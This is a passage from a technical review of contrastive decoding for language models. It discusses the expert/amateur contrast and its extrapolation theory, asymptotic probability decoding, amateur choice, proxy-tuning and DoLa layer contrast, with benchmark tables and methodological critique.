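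The proof takes a few lines. For a given prompt, write the logit of token w in a model of size s as:

L(w, s) = a_w + b_w × log s

Each token has its own starting level a_w and its own slope b_w. Now apply the contrast rule to an expert of size s_e and an amateur of size s_a. The starting levels combine to (1 + β)a_w − βa_w, which is just a_w, so:

score(w) = a_w + b_w × [(1 + β) log s_e − β log s_a]

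This is the logit of w in a model whose log size is the expression in square brackets. Because that expression is the same for every token, the scores are the complete prediction of a single larger model, of size:

s_h = s_e × (s_e / s_a)^β

Chang and colleagues divide the amateur logit by a temperature T, then subtract the result from the expert logit. Dividing O'Brien and Lewis's rule by 1 + β gives the same expression, with T = (1 + β)/β, so a β of 0.5 corresponds to T = 3 and a β of 1 to T = 2. The division leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged but flattens the distribution, which affects sampling.

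For the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, the extrapolation gives a hypothetical model with 6.9 × (6.9 / 0.07), or about 680, billion parameters at T = 2, and about 69 billion at T = 3. If contrast really matched models this large, it would save a great deal of computation.

In Chang and colleagues' own measurements on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, contrast gave the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia only about a third of the improvement that the 12-billion-parameter version achieved, even though they chose the T that worked best on that test. The algebra is sound, so the problem must be the assumption of a straight line. That assumption may be a fair approximation over a short distance and a poor one over a hundredfold increase in size.

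Size is not always the main difference between models either. In the OPT family, the 13-billion-parameter model gave correct answers lower probability than the 6.7-billion one did on four of the question-answering sets that Chang and colleagues tried, and they suspect differences in training details. A line through such a family would partly extrapolate the effects of those differences as well as the effect of size.

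The theorem also does not cover the original method. The proof requires an amateur temperature T above 1, but Li and colleagues set it to 1 for OPT and 0.5 for GPT-2. At T = 1, the formula for the hypothetical size breaks down. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot explain why low temperatures suit some creative writing.

Still, the theory explains several choices that researchers had made by trial and error. A smaller amateur puts more distance between the two points that define the line, and both Li and colleagues and O'Brien and Lewis found that small amateurs worked better than medium-sized ones. The theory also explains why both teams chose models from one family. If the amateur had been trained on different text, the contrast would reverse its biases along with its weaknesses. In Chang and colleagues' example, an amateur that mentions Biden too often would push the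 output toward Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2020 to 2024.

### Obvious blindness

A straight line never levels off, so under the theorem's assumption the token with the steepest slope would eventually take all the probability, even if its proper share is 10%. Chang and colleagues point out that this hurts the easiest answers most, a problem they call "obvious blindness". When the amateur already gives the right answer a high probability, that answer has little room to rise, and a rarer one that only the expert has learned can overtake it.

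Their example is a simple question whose clues point to bees. Both models rank "Bees" first, but only the expert gives "Invertebrates" a substantial probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amateur gives "Bees" 60% and "Invertebrates" 0.5%, while the expert gives them 70% and 10%. At β = 1, "Bees" scores 0.7 × 1.17, or about 0.8, and "Invertebrates" scores 0.1 × 20, or 2. The vaguer answer wins, although many invertebrates can't fly. The mask doesn't remove "Invertebrates", because its 10% is above the 7% cut-off. With a weaker contrast, "Bees" stays ahead as long as β is below about 0.7.

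Chang and colleagues also measured the effect on the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden", where even the smallest Pythia model can predict most of the words. At T = 1, which is the pure ratio, the contrast gave each expected word a probability near zero. At T = 2, the probabilities were still far below those of the actual models. A mask would correct this for words on which the expert is almost certain, but not for an easy answer that shares the probability with a plausible alternative. This may be one reason O'Brien and Lewis found that contrast slightly lowered scores on tests of plain factual recall.

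Subtracting the amateur's prediction removes what is predictable, and whether that is a fault depends on the task. Li and colleagues compare their method to a well-informed speaker talking to a less informed listener. A good speaker says things that are relevant and that the listener could not have predicted. That is a reasonable way to continue a story, but someone who asks a question with an obvious answer still wants that answer.

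### Letting the curve level off

Chang and colleagues' remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, replaces the straight line with a curve that flattens. Model families often include sizes between the amateur and the expert, and these show whether a token's probability is still climbing or has nearly settled. For a falling probability, the method assumes the form:

p(s) = p_∞ + a × exp(−b(s − d))

Here s is the logarithm of model size, and p_∞ is the level the probability approaches as model size grows to infinity. a, b and d set the height, speed and starting point of the decline, before which the curve is flat. When the probability rises with model size, the method fits the same curve to 1 − p. Working with probabilities instead of logits also prevents a tiny amateur probability from producing a huge score.

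Fitting such a curve for every candidate at every step would be too slow, so Chang and colleagues train the amateur in advance. They ran seven Pythia models on a million lines of Wikipedia and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens and a few others. The contrast between the expert and the amateur gives an estimate of p_∞, and a small neural network is trained to produce a curve that ends at this estimate and passes near the recorded probabilities. If no curve fits well, training adjusts the amateur until the estimate improves. The altered amateur is then used exactly as before, with the same amount of computation per token, but the method now requires training.

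One of the paper's experiments tests the diagnosis quite directly, using QASC, a set of science questions that come with relevant facts. If obvious blindness is the problem, the new method should beat ordinary contrast mainly when the prompt includes the facts, which make the answers easy. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer more probability.

| Prediction | QASC, question only | QASC, with facts | LAMBADA |
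|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 8.13 | 5.70 | 2.26 |
| With contrastive decoding | 7.74 | 5.69 | 2.24 |
| With asymptotic probability decoding | 7.77 | 5.02 | 2.13 |
| Pythia 12B | 7.61 | 4.78 | 2.19 |

Contrastive decoding and asymptotic probability decoding perform equally well without the facts, but with them contrastive decoding adds almost nothing to the plain model while asymptotic probability decoding adds a good deal. The theory predicts this pattern, and I think it is the best evidence that obvious blindness is real. The LAMBADA result is a rise in the typical probability of the right word from about 44% to 47%, which is small in absolute terms but enough to beat a model nearly twice the size.

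These figures somewhat overstate how well both decoding methods work. Chang and colleagues picked the best T for each test using the results on that same test. They also kept only questions whose correct answers were among the expert's 20 most probable tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether either method retrieves an answer that the expert ranks lower. The advantage also does not hold reliably in other model families. With OPT, ordinary contrast was slightly better than the new method on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. On LAMBADA, both methods did slightly worse than the plain OPT model. Results with Qwen1.5 were also mixed, perhaps because its smallest model has half a billion parameters and its expert only 4 billion.

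In open-ended writing, asymptotic probability decoding produced fewer unsupported claims than contrastive decoding but more repetition. Chang and colleagues gave the models opening sentences from Wikipedia and counted the names in the continuations that were missing from the relevant articles. With one common sampling setting, the share of such names for OPT fell from 36.0% to 32.3%, while the share of continuations with severe repetition rose from 2.5% to 5.2%. For Pythia, unsupported names fell by only one percentage point. Human raters who checked 150 Pythia continuations scored factuality at 2.07 out of 5, up from 2.00, and saw no difference in overall quality.

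### Errors that cancel and errors that add

Real logits do not lie exactly on any line or curve. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, ask what the scatter does to the result. They treat each model's logit as that of an ideal model plus a random error, with the amateur's errors k times as large as the expert's. The contrast then leaves an error of:

(1 + β) × expert error − β × amateur error

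Suppose that k is 2 and β is 0.5. If the amateur always errs in the same direction as the expert but twice as far, contrast halves the expert's error. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the typical error grows by 80%, because subtracting an unrelated error only adds noise. With these values, contrast reduces the typical error only when the correlation between the two models' errors is above 0.75. A good amateur therefore has to make larger errors than the expert, but mostly in the same direction.

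This is why weakness alone is not enough. Li and colleagues tried using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, as the amateur. It is far weaker than any neural network, and its mistakes have little to do with the expert's. The resulting text was noticeably worse than with a small GPT-2 as the amateur. O'Brien and Lewis found that a 7-billion-parameter amateur made a 65-billion-parameter expert worse at word problems, but a checkpoint of that amateur from a tenth of the way through training made the expert better. The early checkpoint had the same architecture and had been trained on the same kind of text, but it still made mistakes that the finished model no longer made.

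Tao and colleagues tested their account on models briefly fine-tuned on Chinese questions about law, mathematics and logic. They made the expert by moving the fine-tuned model's weights a little further in the direction that fine-tuning had moved them. The best amateur was the fine-tuned model itself, which was the closest to the expert. Using the original model, from before fine-tuning, as the amateur often gave worse results than the fine-tuned model alone, especially in mathematics. These results fit the theory, but only indirectly, because accuracy is a rough proxy for the correlation between errors. They also qualify the advice to make the gap between expert and amateur as wide as possible. Tao and colleagues suggest that this advice works for models of different sizes because both have learned from the same ample data and so still share many errors.

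### How the explanations come apart

Reweighting and extrapolation use the same arithmetic, and they can be impossible to tell apart on a single prompt. Under both explanations, subtraction favors tokens that are more probable under the expert than under the amateur. The explanations differ on why those tokens are more probable under the expert, and therefore on which errors to expect.

The two explanations differ most clearly over what the amateur should be trained on. If contrast works by extrapolating size, the amateur should be trained on the same text as the expert, or the output will reverse the amateur's biases. If it works by reweighting sources, an amateur trained only on careless text would be ideal, since subtracting it would remove the careless source and leave the rest. DExperts, an older method that Li and colleagues describe as the closest to theirs, reverses a model's bias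 on purpose by subtracting a model trained on toxic text to make the output less toxic.

The explanations also differ on how large the ratios can get. In the worked example, the expert gives the careful source three times the weight that the amateur does, so no token's ratio can exceed 3. An answer on which both sources agree has a ratio of exactly 1. At β = 0.5, a rival could therefore overtake it only by starting with more than 58% of the answer's probability. Reweighting alone predicts a mild form of obvious blindness, in which the tokens that overtake obvious answers would be close competitors typical of careful writing.

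Extrapolation sets no such ceiling. The probability of a word that the amateur has barely learned can rise many times over, whether or not careful writers use it more. If the two models differed only in how they weight their sources, the ratio of almost 40,000 for "NetMessage" would require their weights on some source to differ by that factor. It seems far more likely that the small model has a worse estimate of a rare word. Real models differ both in how they weight their sources and in how much they have learned from each one.

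The two accounts make different predictions about factual questions. Suppose the expert has partly learned a date that the amateur has not learned at all, and the date appears equally often in good and bad sources. Extrapolation predicts that contrast will help, because the date's probability rises with model size. Reweighting predicts no gain, because neither kind of source is a better guide to the date. For a popular misconception, reweighting predicts a gain if the expert favors careful sources more than the amateur does. If the expert has instead learned the misconception more thoroughly, contrast will make the wrong answer even more likely.

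## What does contrasting a large model with a small one gain and lose?

Li and colleagues designed contrastive decoding to produce better prose, and first tested it on news stories, Wikipedia articles and books. They gave language models the first 32 words of each text and had them generate the next 256 tokens. The experts were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two OPT models, with 6.7 and 13 billion. Each expert's amateur was the smallest model in the same family, with 100 or 125 million parameters. They weakened the amateur further by showing it only the last token of the prompt. To find continuations with a high total score, they used beam search with five beams.

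### Prose that stays on topic

These are the automatic scores for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model on Wikipedia text:

| Decoding method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Diversity is high when a text rarely repeats short sequences of words. Coherence measures how close the continuation is in meaning to the prompt. Greedy decoding's high coherence score is misleading, because a text that keeps repeating one sentence stays on topic.

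Human raters also found the contrastive text more coherent. On average, they preferred it to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The coherence advantage was smaller with a larger expert. On Wikipedia text, raters favoured contrastive decoding by 71% to 20% with GPT-2 XL and by 56% to 24% with the 13-billion-parameter OPT. But for stories by GPT-2 XL, more raters found the nucleus-sampled text more fluent.

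Some of the improvement came from searching instead of sampling. When Li and colleagues sampled from the contrast scores of GPT-2 XL, MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.85, but coherence fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. Ordinary sampling gave a coherence of 0.56 with GPT-2 XL and 0.57 with GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger, so changing the decoding rule improved coherence far more than using a larger model did.

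A second model may not be the best way to get this improvement. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the method with contrastive search, which has a confusingly similar name but uses only one model. At each step, contrastive search takes the five or six most probable tokens and scores each one like this:

score = 0.4 × probability − 0.6 × similarity to earlier tokens

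The similarity term compares the model's internal representation of the candidate with those of all the earlier tokens and takes the closest match. The method therefore penalises repetition directly. Su and Xu ran both methods on GPT-2 XL, and the automatic and human judgements pointed in opposite directions:

| Kind of text | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | Raters preferring decoding | Raters preferring search |
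|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.2 | 84.1 | 29.5% | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 | 78.0 | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| Stories | 93.2 | 84.7 | 32.0% | 67.0% |

They conclude that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences accurately. Contrastive search scores higher on their own automatic measure of coherence, but that measure isn't much better as a guide. It is the average log-probability that another language model gives the text, so the endless loops of greedy decoding get the highest score. The human ratings are therefore better evidence, although an independent repeat would be useful, because only four people rated texts for 150 prompts and Su had helped to invent contrastive search. Still, the raters' two-to-one preference for contrastive search suggests that a simple penalty on repetition can do much of what the amateur does for prose, perhaps better.

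Li and colleagues also report that using a small summarisation model as the amateur gave worse results than ordinary beam search in summarisation. They suggest that in such tasks the most likely outputs of both models are already good, so subtracting the small model's prediction removes good text along with bad.

### Word problems

O'Brien and Lewis applied the method to reasoning instead of prose. Their experts were LLaMA models from 2023 with 7 to 65 billion parameters and no post-training. The usual amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same design and training data. Each prompt included eight solved examples, which led the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, a format called chain of thought. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems under greedy decoding.

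| Contrast strength | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (no contrast) | 10.7% | 17.0% | 35.2% | 51.0% |
| β = 0.25 | 11.5% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 57.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 13.6% | 22.9% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
| β = 1 | 11.0% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 44.6% |

A moderate contrast helps experts of every size. At β = 1, the largest expert does worse than with no contrast, while the smaller ones keep some of their gains. O'Brien and Lewis observe that a strong contrast is riskier when the expert and the amateur are far apart.

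These results also roughly test the idea that contrast imitates a larger model. By the formula of Chang and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter expert at β = 0.5 should behave like a model with about 38 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 17.0% to 22.9%, about a third of the way to the 35.2% that the 30-billion-parameter model reached without contrast. At β = 1, the largest expert should behave like a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but its accuracy fell.

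When O'Brien and Lewis sampled 20 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, contrast raised the 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%. This is some of the best evidence that contrast does more than sharpen the distribution. A majority vote already picks the model's most common answer, so a method that only made such answers more likely should add little. The earlier ablation found that the plausibility mask alone did add little.

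Contrast adds only 3.25% to the total computation, even counting the slightly longer solutions it produces. Voting over 20 samples takes about 20 times as much computation as writing one solution, but it gains 17 points, compared with about 6 for contrast.

The largest expert's gains were less consistent on other sets of word problems. Its accuracy rose by 4.7 points on ASDiv and 3.6 on AQuA, but fell by 1.3 on SVAMP. O'Brien and Lewis also used the contrast to rank answers to multiple-choice questions without generating text. At β = 1, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.0% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. At β = 0.5, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on a set of hard science questions and changed by a point or less on the other six tests.

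These numbers were impressive in 2023, and the best GSM8K score narrowly beat the 57.1% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-3.5. Newer models leave much less room for improvement on GSM8K. Qwen-2.5-32B, which has half as many parameters as the largest LLaMA expert, scores 93.1% before any post-training.

### Reasoning improves and recall does not

On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts such as names and requires no reasoning, the same settings lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 69.9%. O'Brien and Lewis noticed that many correct answers are marked wrong under the test's answer key, so they read 100 supposedly wrong answers from each method and found that nearly half were right. Correcting for this raises the scores to about 85.8% and 83.7%, still a gap of about two points. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, also fell by about two points.

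These losses are small, and O'Brien and Lewis did not tune β for recall. But it matters that they are losses, because one might expect a large model's advantage over a small one to be greatest on facts. Subtracting the amateur should help when only the expert has learned a fact. When both have learned it, the subtraction penalizes the right answer, which is the "obvious blindness" that Chang and colleagues describe. When neither has, the difference between them is mostly noise. The overall fall of two points suggests that the losses outweighed the gains, though subtraction may still have helped on rarer facts. Splitting the questions by whether the amateur could answer them alone would test this explanation.

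Chain of thought seems essential for contrast to help. When O'Brien and Lewis removed the reasoning from the examples, so that the model only gave an answer, contrast did not consistently improve results on GSM8K. It also did not help on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where the 65-billion-parameter expert's score fell from 10.6% to 10.3%. They suspect that both tasks were too hard for the expert, leaving it little advantage over the amateur for contrast to amplify.

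Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, however. Without contrast, the 7-billion-parameter expert scored 10.7% on GSM8K, almost the same as the largest expert scored on MATH, yet contrast still raised its score by three points. Perhaps contrast helps a model choose the next step but not carry it out. A model that must answer immediately has no steps to choose between, and competition problems require harder calculations.

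O'Brien and Lewis looked for this kind of pattern by sorting the mistakes on 100 GSM8K questions:

| Main error | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 8 |
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstood the problem | 24 | 21 |
| Excessive repetition | 4 | 3 |
| Total wrong | 54 | 52 |

The table fits the idea that contrast improves planning and harms calculation, but it is weak evidence. The totals differ by only two questions, and a few borderline judgements could erase any of the differences. A test on bare multiplication and subtraction problems gives some further support for the harm to calculation, since contrast lowered the largest model's accuracy from 58.4% to 57.6%. The loss is tiny, but it shows that the gains on word problems don't come from better calculation.

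A comparison of 26,000 sampled solutions is more informative. Contrast raised the share of correct solutions from 44.6% to 51.1%, while the average solution grew by only two characters and the share with a readable final answer rose only from 95.2% to 95.6%. Better formatting therefore explains almost none of the gain. The solutions also reused fewer words from the question. Copying is an easy way to continue a text but adds no new information, so a small model plausibly does it too often, and subtracting the small model's prediction may discourage it. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that less copying may be linked to better reasoning, but they did not test whether it caused the improvement.

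### Choosing the amateur

An amateur can be too strong or too weak. Li and colleagues tried pairs of GPT-2 models of different sizes and got the best text from the largest expert with the smallest amateur. An amateur larger than the expert made the text worse. Using the same model in both roles made the text very repetitive, because the two predictions were identical and there was no difference to contrast. The much weaker trigram model described earlier had too little in common with the expert and reached a MAUVE score of only 0.73.

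O'Brien and Lewis tried other ways to produce a weak prediction. These are the GSM8K scores of the 65-billion-parameter expert at β = 0.5:

| Amateur | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 1.5B model | 56.8% |
| 7B model, 10% of the way through training | 57.0% |
| 7B model, 23% of the way through training | 56.8% |
| 7B model, fully trained | 49.9% |
| The expert itself, shown wrong solutions | 52.0% |

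For the last row, they collected wrong solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model and gave them to the expert as its examples. They hoped the badly prompted expert would make typical mistakes that the contrast could remove. But the bad examples didn't weaken it enough. It still solved 41.3% of the problems, compared with 13.5% when the prompt contained no reasoning. Even wrong solutions apparently teach a model to work step by step. Adding the bad examples to the method with the small amateur reduced that method's accuracy from 56.8% to 54.7%.

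It is harder to explain why the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model does harm. It solves only about one GSM8K problem in ten, so it is not really too good at the task. The extrapolation theorem doesn't predict harm either. It implies that the pair should imitate a model with about 200 billion parameters.

Tao and colleagues' account of errors offers a possible answer. If the amateur's errors are no larger than the expert's, then at β = 0.5 the contrast multiplies the typical error by √(2.5 − 1.5r), where r is the correlation between the two models' errors. Since r can't exceed 1, this factor is never below 1, so contrast can't reduce the error. With a correlation of 0.8, the error grows by 14%. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter model may be close enough to this case on the individual tokens of a solution, even though it rarely gets all of them right. An early checkpoint makes larger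 mistakes, many of which the expert may share in a milder form.

This explanation is untested, because nobody has measured those errors directly for the LLaMA models. But it fits the results for partly trained amateurs, and a later experiment with much smaller models also favoured an early checkpoint. O'Brien and Lewis warn that how useful a checkpoint is might depend on the order of the training data. Early checkpoints are also hard to get unless the developer has released them.

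In *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025) propose using several amateurs at once, arguing that a single small model shows only some of the ways text can go wrong. The amateurs could be small models, word-sequence models and models trained on informal or biased text. One version of the method subtracts the average of the amateurs' predictions, and another applies a penalty only where most of the amateurs agree. Averaging makes sense under Tao and colleagues' account, because unrelated errors partly cancel, leaving the errors the amateurs share. Sen and colleagues report better fluency, coherence and diversity than with a single amateur. A stricter test would compare their method with one carefully chosen amateur on reasoning problems, because any method that reduces repetition improves open-ended writing so much.

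### How much difference remains in newer models

Small models in newer families are much better than those of 2022, so using one as the amateur may help less. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, including Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters and Qwen models with 8 billion and 1.7 billion. For the token that contrastive decoding ranked first, the expert's and amateur's probabilities differed by less than a factor of 2.7 at 81% of positions.

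At β = 0.5, a factor of 2.7 changes a token's weight by a factor of about 1.6 before renormalising, which is enough to reverse only a close decision. For most tokens, the amateur's prediction therefore makes little difference, although the method still has to compute it. The contrast can still be useful, because a few tokens can decide whether a solution succeeds.

That computation is no longer negligible. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model is about a fifth the size of its expert, whereas O'Brien and Lewis's amateur was about a fortieth. Liu and colleagues reduce the delay with speculative decoding, in which a fast drafting model proposes several tokens and the larger models check them together. Their drafting model imitates only the expert, and they use the amateur only for the check. On average, this made greedy decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding in their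 main tests, without changing the distribution of the output. Also teaching the drafting model about the contrast brought no consistent benefit, because its errors were usually larger than the contrast it was supposed to learn.

Other recent work uses the contrast for different purposes. *DoubtLess* (2026) uses a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to shorten the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter one. In tests on other model families, the method removed far more reasoning tokens than an instruction to be concise. *LightReasoner* (2025) uses the difference between an expert model and an amateur one as a training signal, so only one model has to run after training.

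*Less is More* (2025) found contrastive decoding less accurate than classifier-free guidance. It built a method that applies guidance to Ling-mini-2.0, which reached 71.25% accuracy, then replaced the guidance with contrastive decoding. Accuracy was lower at both contrast strengths tested. The paper calls this proof that guidance is superior, which is too strong a conclusion from one model. Its formula also gives the amateur a different prompt from the expert's, so the test does not isolate the effect of model size.

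### Borrowing a small model's training

A small model can also supply something to add. The method in Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, trains a small model with reinforcement learning, measures how its logits have changed, and adds the change to a large model that has had no such training:

score = large base logit + λ × (small trained logit − small base logit)

This is the same arithmetic as in the proxy-tuning that Hayase and colleagues tested across vocabularies. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) traces the idea to emulated fine-tuning. The justification assumes that training maximises a reward while a penalty of strength c keeps the model close to its starting point. The optimal model's probabilities are then the original ones multiplied by exp(reward / c) and renormalised. The change in log-probability is therefore the reward divided by c, plus a constant, and can be added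 to another model's logits. A reward recovered from a small model may not suit a large one, so this has to be tested.

Ouyang and colleagues first checked how much reinforcement learning changes a model's output. They took 50 solutions by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model trained this way and fed them to its base model one token at a time. The base model's top choice matched the next token 95% of the time. Many of the mismatches came at points where the trained model checked its work, went back a step or tried another approach. If the useful changes are confined to a few such tokens, a small model might be able to supply them.

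They then added the changes from a trained 14-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion-parameter base model, with λ = 1:

| Test | 32B base | 14B trained | 32B base with 14B changes | 32B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6% | 78.2% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 14.4% | 18.3% | 27.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5% | 58.7% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| Minerva | 21.0% | 32.2% | 34.2% | 33.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1% | 42.9% | 43.5% | 44.9% |
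| GSM8K | 93.1% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 95.7% |

Ouyang and colleagues emphasise that the combination recovers most of the gap between the large base model and the large trained model. The average recovery is 85%, but it falls to 63% when the changes come from a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the small trained model, with 14 billion parameters, already scores well above the large base model. Averaged over the six tests, the large base model scores 45.3%, the small trained model 53.5%, the combination 56.2% and the large trained model 58.8%. The combination is therefore only 2.7 points better than the small trained model alone, and it requires running three models.

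The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Ouyang and colleagues decoded the base models greedily and averaged the others over 32 sampled runs. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the base model's 3.3% represents one correct answer.

A similar experiment with an older model family gave mixed results. Changes from a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama raised the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-70B from 56.1% to 82.2%, but its AIME score rose only from zero to 2.8%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the GSM8K score rose so much because the small model had trained on problems from that benchmark. Another possibility is that the base model could already solve many of these easy problems but needed help presenting its answers.

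The combination kept a wide range of solutions, which reinforcement learning often narrows. With up to 32 attempts at each problem, it solved at least as many as the large trained model on all six tests, and it beat the base model on some. Ouyang and colleagues think the wide range may come from combining the knowledge of several models. If so, some of the extra solutions may come from the small models rather than from hidden knowledge in the large one.

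### Text for training other models

A developer who uses contrast to generate training data needs to run the extra model only while generating that data. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) tried this with models of 100 million parameters. A model trained on a corpus of 100 million words generated about 100 million tokens of new text. New models then trained on a mixture of 70% original and 30% generated text.

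| Generated text | Average change across seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.46 |
| Ordinary sampling | +2.96% | 23.56 |
| Sampling with the mask alone | +0.66% | 24.33 |
| Contrastive decoding | +4.90% | 23.73 |

These are relative changes. On a test of keeping track of objects through a story, for example, the contrastive text raised accuracy from 27.8% to 30.4%, while ordinary samples raised it to 28.1%. Ordinary samples were better for grammar and for predicting the next token. This fits the idea that contrast removes easy, predictable language, which a model needs plenty of to learn grammar.

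The advantage of contrast is probably smaller than the table suggests. Its contrastive row uses the best of 12 amateur models, an early checkpoint from step 500. The best of the smaller models gave an improvement of 3.55%, only slightly more than ordinary sampling. Restricting sampling to the 200 most likely tokens improved both methods, to 5.69% with contrast and 3.65% without.

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, used much larger models and a different kind of amateur. Their expert was a post-trained model, and the amateur was the same model before post-training. They wanted to suppress what the two have in common, mostly knowledge from pretraining, and emphasise the ability to follow instructions. They used versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with 8 to 30 billion parameters to generate responses to about 250,000 user requests,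 then trained three base models of similar or smaller size on those responses.

On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, the students trained on contrastive responses scored higher than those trained on ordinary ones in all nine teacher-student pairings. The average win rate rose by about five points. Adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers, the score rose by 3.4 points on average and fell for one pairing. On MT-Bench, a smaller test of conversation, five pairings improved and four got slightly worse.

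A separate language model rated the contrastive responses about the same as the ordinary ones, although students learned more from them. Ichinose and colleagues argue that contrast isolates the effects of post-training. They found that training on the contrastive responses moved the students' weights in a direction closer to the one post-training had moved the teacher's. Their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that contrast simply selects better answers. This kind of contrast apparently offered little to a user who wants one good response from an already post-trained model.

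## Does contrasting late layers with early ones bring out facts?

A separate amateur model takes up memory and has to share the expert's vocabulary. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by taking the amateur's prediction from inside the expert. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. To make a model's statements more accurate, DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") subtracts the prediction at an early layer from the prediction at the last one. The theory is that early layers handle grammar and familiar word patterns while later layers add facts, so the difference should contain mostly facts.

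### Reading a prediction from an early layer

Each layer takes a vector of numbers for every token and adds an update to it. After the last layer, the output head converts the vector at the current position into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Since each layer adds to the vector without changing its number of entries, one can also apply the output head to the vector from an earlier layer. This is called early exit, and engineers developed it to save time by stopping the computation once a prediction seems settled.

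DoLa carries out five steps for each new token:

1. Compute the last layer's probabilities as usual.
2. Apply the output head to every second layer in a chosen range.
3. Find the layer in that range whose prediction differs most from the last layer's.
4. Remove the tokens that fail the plausibility mask, with α at 0.1.
5. Score each remaining token by log(last-layer probability / early-layer probability), and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

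The third step uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If p is the last layer's distribution, q is the early layer's and m is the average of the two, then:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m)

It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches log 2, or about 0.69, when they have no tokens in common.

In Chuang and colleagues' main example, the model has to name the capital of Washington State. Seattle is a plausible-sounding answer and has a high probability at every layer, while the probability of Olympia, the correct answer, rises in the later layers. With made-up numbers and only three tokens, the calculation looks like this:

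| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Last ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 50% | 48% | 0.96 |
| Olympia | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| Tacoma | 45% | 12% | 0.27 |

The divergence between the two columns is 0.13. Greedy decoding picks Seattle, but after the contrast Olympia has 87% of the probability. DoLa ranks tokens by the ratio alone, as Li and colleagues did, so its contrast is much stronger than O'Brien and Lewis's with β = 0.5.

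The early layer can change from token to token because some tokens seem to need more layers than others. When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the top layers. Its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, had stopped changing by the middle of the network.

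Chuang and colleagues checked this pattern on about 3,250 examples from a news dataset with labelled names. For tokens in names, the layer that differed most from the last one was layer 20 or higher 59% of the time, compared with 22% for other tokens. For those other tokens, the most different layer was usually layer 0, the word embeddings before any layer has processed them.

DoLa tends to repeat itself in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues add a repetition penalty that lowers the scores of tokens already used. The penalty helped DoLa on reasoning tests but hurt ordinary decoding. They also divide the network's layers into two to four ranges and use validation data to choose a range for each test. The highest range worked best on TruthfulQA, while the lowest, which includes layer 0, worked best on every other test.

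### Results on the first LLaMA models

The main experiments used the four original LLaMA models, without post-training. In the table, the first number in each cell is for ordinary decoding and the second is for DoLa.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
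| TruthfulQA, answers both true and informative | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
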